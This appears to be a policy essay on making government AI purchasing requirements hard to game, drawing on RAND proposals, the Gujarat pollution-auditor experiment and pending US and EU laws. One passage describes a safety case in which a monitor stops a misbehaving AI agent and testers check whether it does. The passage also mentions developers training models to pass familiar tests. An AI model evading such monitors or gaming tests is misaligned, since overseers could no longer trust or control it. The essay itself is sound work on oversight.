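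The evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic blamed the open network on a misunderstanding with its partner, not on haste, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake. But Anthropic also said that its staff had been building training environments faster than ever and that its reviewers could not keep up, which is easier to explain if the company was racing its rivals.

If competition is holding back safety practices, a common requirement could get leaders as well as laggards to improve, because no developer would fall behind its rivals by complying. This protection would matter a great deal for monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the models themselves, but little for a network check that takes a few minutes.

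## How could a purchasing requirement be made hard to game?

A common requirement protects a careful developer from its rivals only if the rivals cannot meet it more cheaply with paperwork. Earlier security schemes had this problem, and two American proposals for buying AI tried to learn from them. One of the main weaknesses is that companies usually choose and pay their own assessors. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

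### Two proposals for federal buyers

Schoemaker, a US Air Force major, wrote the earlier proposal, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), during a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It recommends that the government sort AI systems by risk, require audits only for the riskier ones, train the officials who buy AI, and write incident reporting into contracts. The government could use private auditors, but officials should make the final decision about each supplier.

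The case for audits is that defence contractors overstated their compliance when they assessed their own security. In a 2022 survey of 300 suppliers that Schoemaker cites, 70% claimed to comply but only 13% met the minimum. The case for training government staff is that the Defense Department did not set training requirements for its own staff until 2020, three years after the deadline for contractors to meet the security rules.

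Schoemaker expected outside auditing to work for AI partly because auditors would examine one product instead of a whole company's practices. Auditing only the product is sensible for a buyer with tens of thousands of suppliers. But a product audit cannot show whether the developer would notice a danger in its next model, and there are few enough frontier developers that auditors could examine each company as well.

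A year later, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND published a more detailed plan in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025). They studied seven American security regimes, which cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, classified work and defence contractors' computers. They also drew on FedRAMP and 17 interviews. They concluded that a regime needs four elements, and found examples of what happens when one is weak.

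| Element | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | At one point the health department had only 60 investigators for rules that cover more than a million organisations |
| Security requirements | Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade |
| Verification | Some tools for checking payment-card security missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates |
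| Enforcement | A firm that does not depend on government contracts can give up classified work rather than comply |

These examples are better evidence of how regimes fail than of what makes them succeed. Companies publish so little about their security that Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes protected security best.

### How federal authorisation would work

One of RAND's options would extend FedRAMP from cloud services to AI developers. The White House budget office would set the policy, and a standard contract clause would put it into effect. A developer would go through six steps:

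1. Federal officials set an impact level of low, moderate or high, depending on how agencies would use the model and how sensitive their data is.
2. The developer writes a security plan that explains how it meets the requirements for that level.
3. The developer chooses an accredited outside firm, which tests its security.
4. Officials review the evidence and decide whether to authorise the developer. If they do, agencies may buy from it.
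5. The authorisation lasts for a set period, such as two years. During that time the developer scans for weaknesses, reports incidents, undergoes audits and has a new assessment after any major change to a model.
6. If the developer falls short, it must propose a remedy and a deadline. If it does not follow through, officials can bar it from new federal work or revoke the authorisation.

Mitch and colleagues intend this to close the gap FedRAMP leaves when agencies use a model through an approved cloud service. The developer's own computers would now have to meet the requirements too.

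The highest level, which covers Secret and Top Secret data, requires the equivalent of RAND's top security level, SL5, which developers are unlikely to reach before 2028 or 2029. Until then, the Pentagon would have to either stop using frontier models for classified work or begin the scheme with waivers. The Pentagon would do better to set a lower interim level, with dates for each further step.

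Mitch and colleagues compared this option with three others:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards under a new law | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

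The ratings are not entirely consistent. They are the judgements of the researchers, who describe the burden of industry certification as moderate in a later comparison in the same report. Authorisation scores in the middle mainly because developers can decline to take part. Officials therefore cannot make the requirements so strict that developers would rather give up the government's business, which is not worth very much to the largest ones.

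RAND's plan also lets developers choose their assessors, as the CMM did, so even an accredited firm would have a reason to please the developer that hired it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement for factories. Factories that could pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year, and each one hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, so they were probably making up some of the numbers.

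Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size and left one group under the old system. For the other group, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Factories under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
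- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% exceeded it. Most of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

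The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at factories they had been assigned to than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than 50%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Similarly, an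 honest grade would probably change an AI developer's practices only if a worse grade could mean losing the contract.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but they had not randomised its timing, so something else may have caused the jump. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

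### What could a buyer of AI copy?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If assessing ten frontier developers took about 30 people at $500,000 a year each, the work would cost $15 million a year, or $1.5 million per developer. The government could pay this itself or charge each developer a fee that does not depend on the result. The contract would also have to guarantee the assessors' access.

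Random assignment would be much weaker than in Gujarat. If the government accredits four teams and two have a conflict of interest with a developer, either of the other two could be assigned. The developer would have an even chance of guessing which one, and would probably meet both again. A team also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work of this kind. A reasonable compromise would be to rotate teams every two years. The developer could object to a team with a conflict of interest but could not choose its replacement.

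Re-checks do not require many extra people. If a second team repeats a random 20% of findings, an assessor who hides one problem has an 80% chance of going undetected, but that chance falls to about 11% (0.8¹⁰) for an assessor who hides ten. Government security testers could do some of this work, since they already offer free tests to defence contractors.

The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. Another engineer can check whether a pollution reading is correct by measuring again the following week. Whether a developer's managers take safety warnings seriously is a matter of judgement, and an assessor whose pay depended on agreeing with a second team would have a reason to give the conventional answer.

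A buyer could instead pay assessors for finding faults that it planted. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme like this, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With help from one or two of the developer's staff, officials could put a file of random numbers, labelled as model weights, on a poorly protected server. An assessor who really searched for stray copies would find it.

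### Closing the other loopholes

Even an honest assessor can produce a misleading grade if the rules let the developer choose what it covers or keep using it after it is out of date. Several of the earlier failures suggest a specific rule:

| Decision | Earlier failure | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the grade covers | Suppliers advertised a sample of projects as the whole company | List every large training run, site and copy of the weights, including those at partner firms, and state which ones the assessors examined |
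| How long it lasts | Original CMM ratings never expired | One year |
| What reopens it | Companies changed a great deal while a rating was still valid | A major new model or a serious incident reopens the areas it affects |
| What buyers and the public see | The Software Engineering Institute kept results confidential | Publish the grade, date and coverage, and give buyers the full findings |
| How it affects the award | One disputed goal could disqualify a good bidder | Set a minimum for a few critical practices and score the rest |
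| What a false statement costs | Cheating could be cheaper than complying | Set the penalty in the contract and check more often |

Developers release models so often that a full reassessment for each one would never end. A new model should prompt assessors to re-examine the dangerous-capability tests and the safeguards, but not how the company vets its staff. Automatically revoking the grade after an incident would discourage developers from reporting incidents. It would be better to review the cause of a reported incident and revoke the grade only if the developer hid the incident or failed to fix it.

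Officials could wait until the repair deadline has passed before publishing a security weakness, because publishing it before the developer has fixed it would help thieves. Mitch and colleagues suggest deadlines of 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones in their mandatory scheme. Publication matters most if other customers care about the result. The US health department lists breaches affecting more than 500 people on a public page, often called the "wall of shame", and a hospital can lose patients' trust by appearing there.

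A buyer that sets a minimum standard has to decide what to do when a developer narrowly fails. Suppose an assessment team has a 20% chance of wrongly failing a good developer and the same chance of wrongly passing a poor one. If every developer that fails gets a second opinion from an independent team, and one pass is enough, the chance of excluding a good developer falls from 20% to 4%, but the chance of admitting a poor one rises from 20% to 36%. Second opinions therefore suit scored practices better than critical ones. For a critical practice, such as keeping a test network offline, the buyer can repeat the check instead.

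Penalties and checks can partly replace each other. If a developer saves $30 million by cheating and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $150 million for cheating to lose money on average. That is more than the $100 million a year that a large Pentagon agreement might bring in. If better checks raise the chance to 60%, a penalty of just over $50 million is enough. Damages under the False Claims Act depend on the government's losses, which may be hard to calculate when a model works well and only the claims about its testing were false. Setting the penalty amount in the contract would avoid a dispute over those losses.

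### Combining grades with safety cases and model tests

A buyer also needs evidence about the particular model. It can test the model or ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to find and repair weaknesses in its computer network. In the safety case, the developer might argue that the agent cannot reach anything outside the network, that a person must approve each change, and that a monitor will stop the agent if it misbehaves. A process grade doesn't cover this network, but it helps the agency judge whether the developer would have noticed and reported a test in which the monitor failed. The agency's own testers can then tell the agent to do something forbidden and see whether the monitor stops it.

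The process grade also affects how much a buyer should trust a clean test result. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious flaw, and that a disciplined developer's tests catch 90% of such flaws while a careless developer's catch 50%. Suppose also that the government's tests catch 70%, independently of the developer's, and that no test gives a false alarm.

| | Chance of a flaw after the developer's clean result | Chance after a clean government test as well |
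|---|---|---|
| Disciplined developer | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Careless developer | 5.3% | 1.6% |

On these assumptions, a careless developer's model is still riskier after the government has tested it than a disciplined developer's model was before. The agency should therefore test more, or allow the model fewer powers, when the developer's grade is low. The government's testing helps this much only if officials design their own tests instead of rerunning the developer's.

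The three kinds of evidence are also vulnerable to different tricks. A developer can write impressive procedures that nobody follows, but these will not help its model in a surprise test. It can train a model to do well on familiar tests, but an assessor with access to the training records may notice. It can leave awkward results out of a safety case, but this is harder if the assessor has already seen them. A developer could still defeat all three, but it would have to deceive several groups of people without contradicting itself.

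A practical schedule would have assessors examine the company every year, government testers examine each major model, and agencies ask for a safety case only when a failure could do serious harm. An office that wants a chatbot to summarise public documents could rely on the yearly assessment and the model tests.

### Who bears the burden?

Mitch and colleagues report that many firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the rules for classified information and cybersecurity as a barrier to federal contracts. Schoemaker cites an official estimate that outside certification under CMMC costs $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for self-assessment.

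Most small AI suppliers do not train frontier models, however, so a requirement aimed at frontier developers could exempt them. A ten-person company that sells agencies a tool built on Claude would name the model and rely on Anthropic's grade. The government would then need a rule for which developers to assess. For their mandatory scheme, Mitch and colleagues suggest using the amount of computation in training, with the strictest duties for models above 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but models below it can be dangerous too, so officials should be able to bring a smaller model under the requirement after testing it.

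A small company that does train a frontier model has a stronger complaint, because its established rivals already have compliance staff and past assessments, and they probably helped write the standard. The government could pay for a newcomer's first assessment and let it bid with a plan for reaching the minimum by a fixed date. The government would then sometimes buy from a developer with weak practices. Restricting these contracts to low-risk uses would limit the harm, but the most valuable work would still go to established companies for a while.

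Delay is easier to reduce, because assessors can do most of their work before a new model is ready. Only the model tests and any reopened parts of the grade would need to be done in the weeks around release. If the assessors miss their deadline, the old grade could remain valid for a short, fixed period. Otherwise developers would be penalized for the government's shortage of staff, and agencies would soon ask for waivers.

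The effect on innovation depends on how officials write the requirements. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that contains dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence makes little sense on an open campus, but requiring control over who enters the building lets the university choose a better method. Officials could likewise require an AI developer to show that a skilled team cannot steal its weights, without requiring a particular brand of hardware. But assessors must then judge whether unfamiliar methods work, and they will disagree more often. Precise rules are still better for simple precautions that developers have no good reason to vary.

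Some critics also worry that strict rules would give an advantage to developers in China, who may not have to follow them. This objection is stronger against a law than against a purchasing requirement, because a developer that fails to qualify to sell to the government can still release its model to everyone else. But if the requirement works as intended and changes how a company treats all its models, some of the burden will fall on its commercial products too.

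### Purchasing beside binding law

A developer can avoid a purchasing requirement by not selling to the government, but a law is harder to avoid. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, or 20 times the yearly value of a large Pentagon agreement. The Commission can therefore put pressure on developers for which government contracts hardly matter.

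The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

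In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described another House bill, H.R. 9925, as a possible first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further than audits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws.

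These were among dozens of AI bills in Congress, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None was close to passing in mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. A purchasing requirement could start sooner, because the government can change its contract rules without a new law. Congress has already ordered the Defense Department to change its contract rules on security.

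Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards can draw on more expertise than government rules, adapt faster and work across borders. They concede that such standards are not binding and that industry can capture the process of writing them. A purchasing requirement would help with the first problem, since a government can make a voluntary standard compulsory for anyone who wants to sell to it. It would not prevent industry capture, so officials should be free to add their own requirements in case developers write a weak standard.

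Purchasing could also make a later law easier to carry out. If Congress did require audits twice a year, a government that had already paid for several rounds of assessments would have trained some of the auditors and would know which of its criteria developers had found easiest to game.
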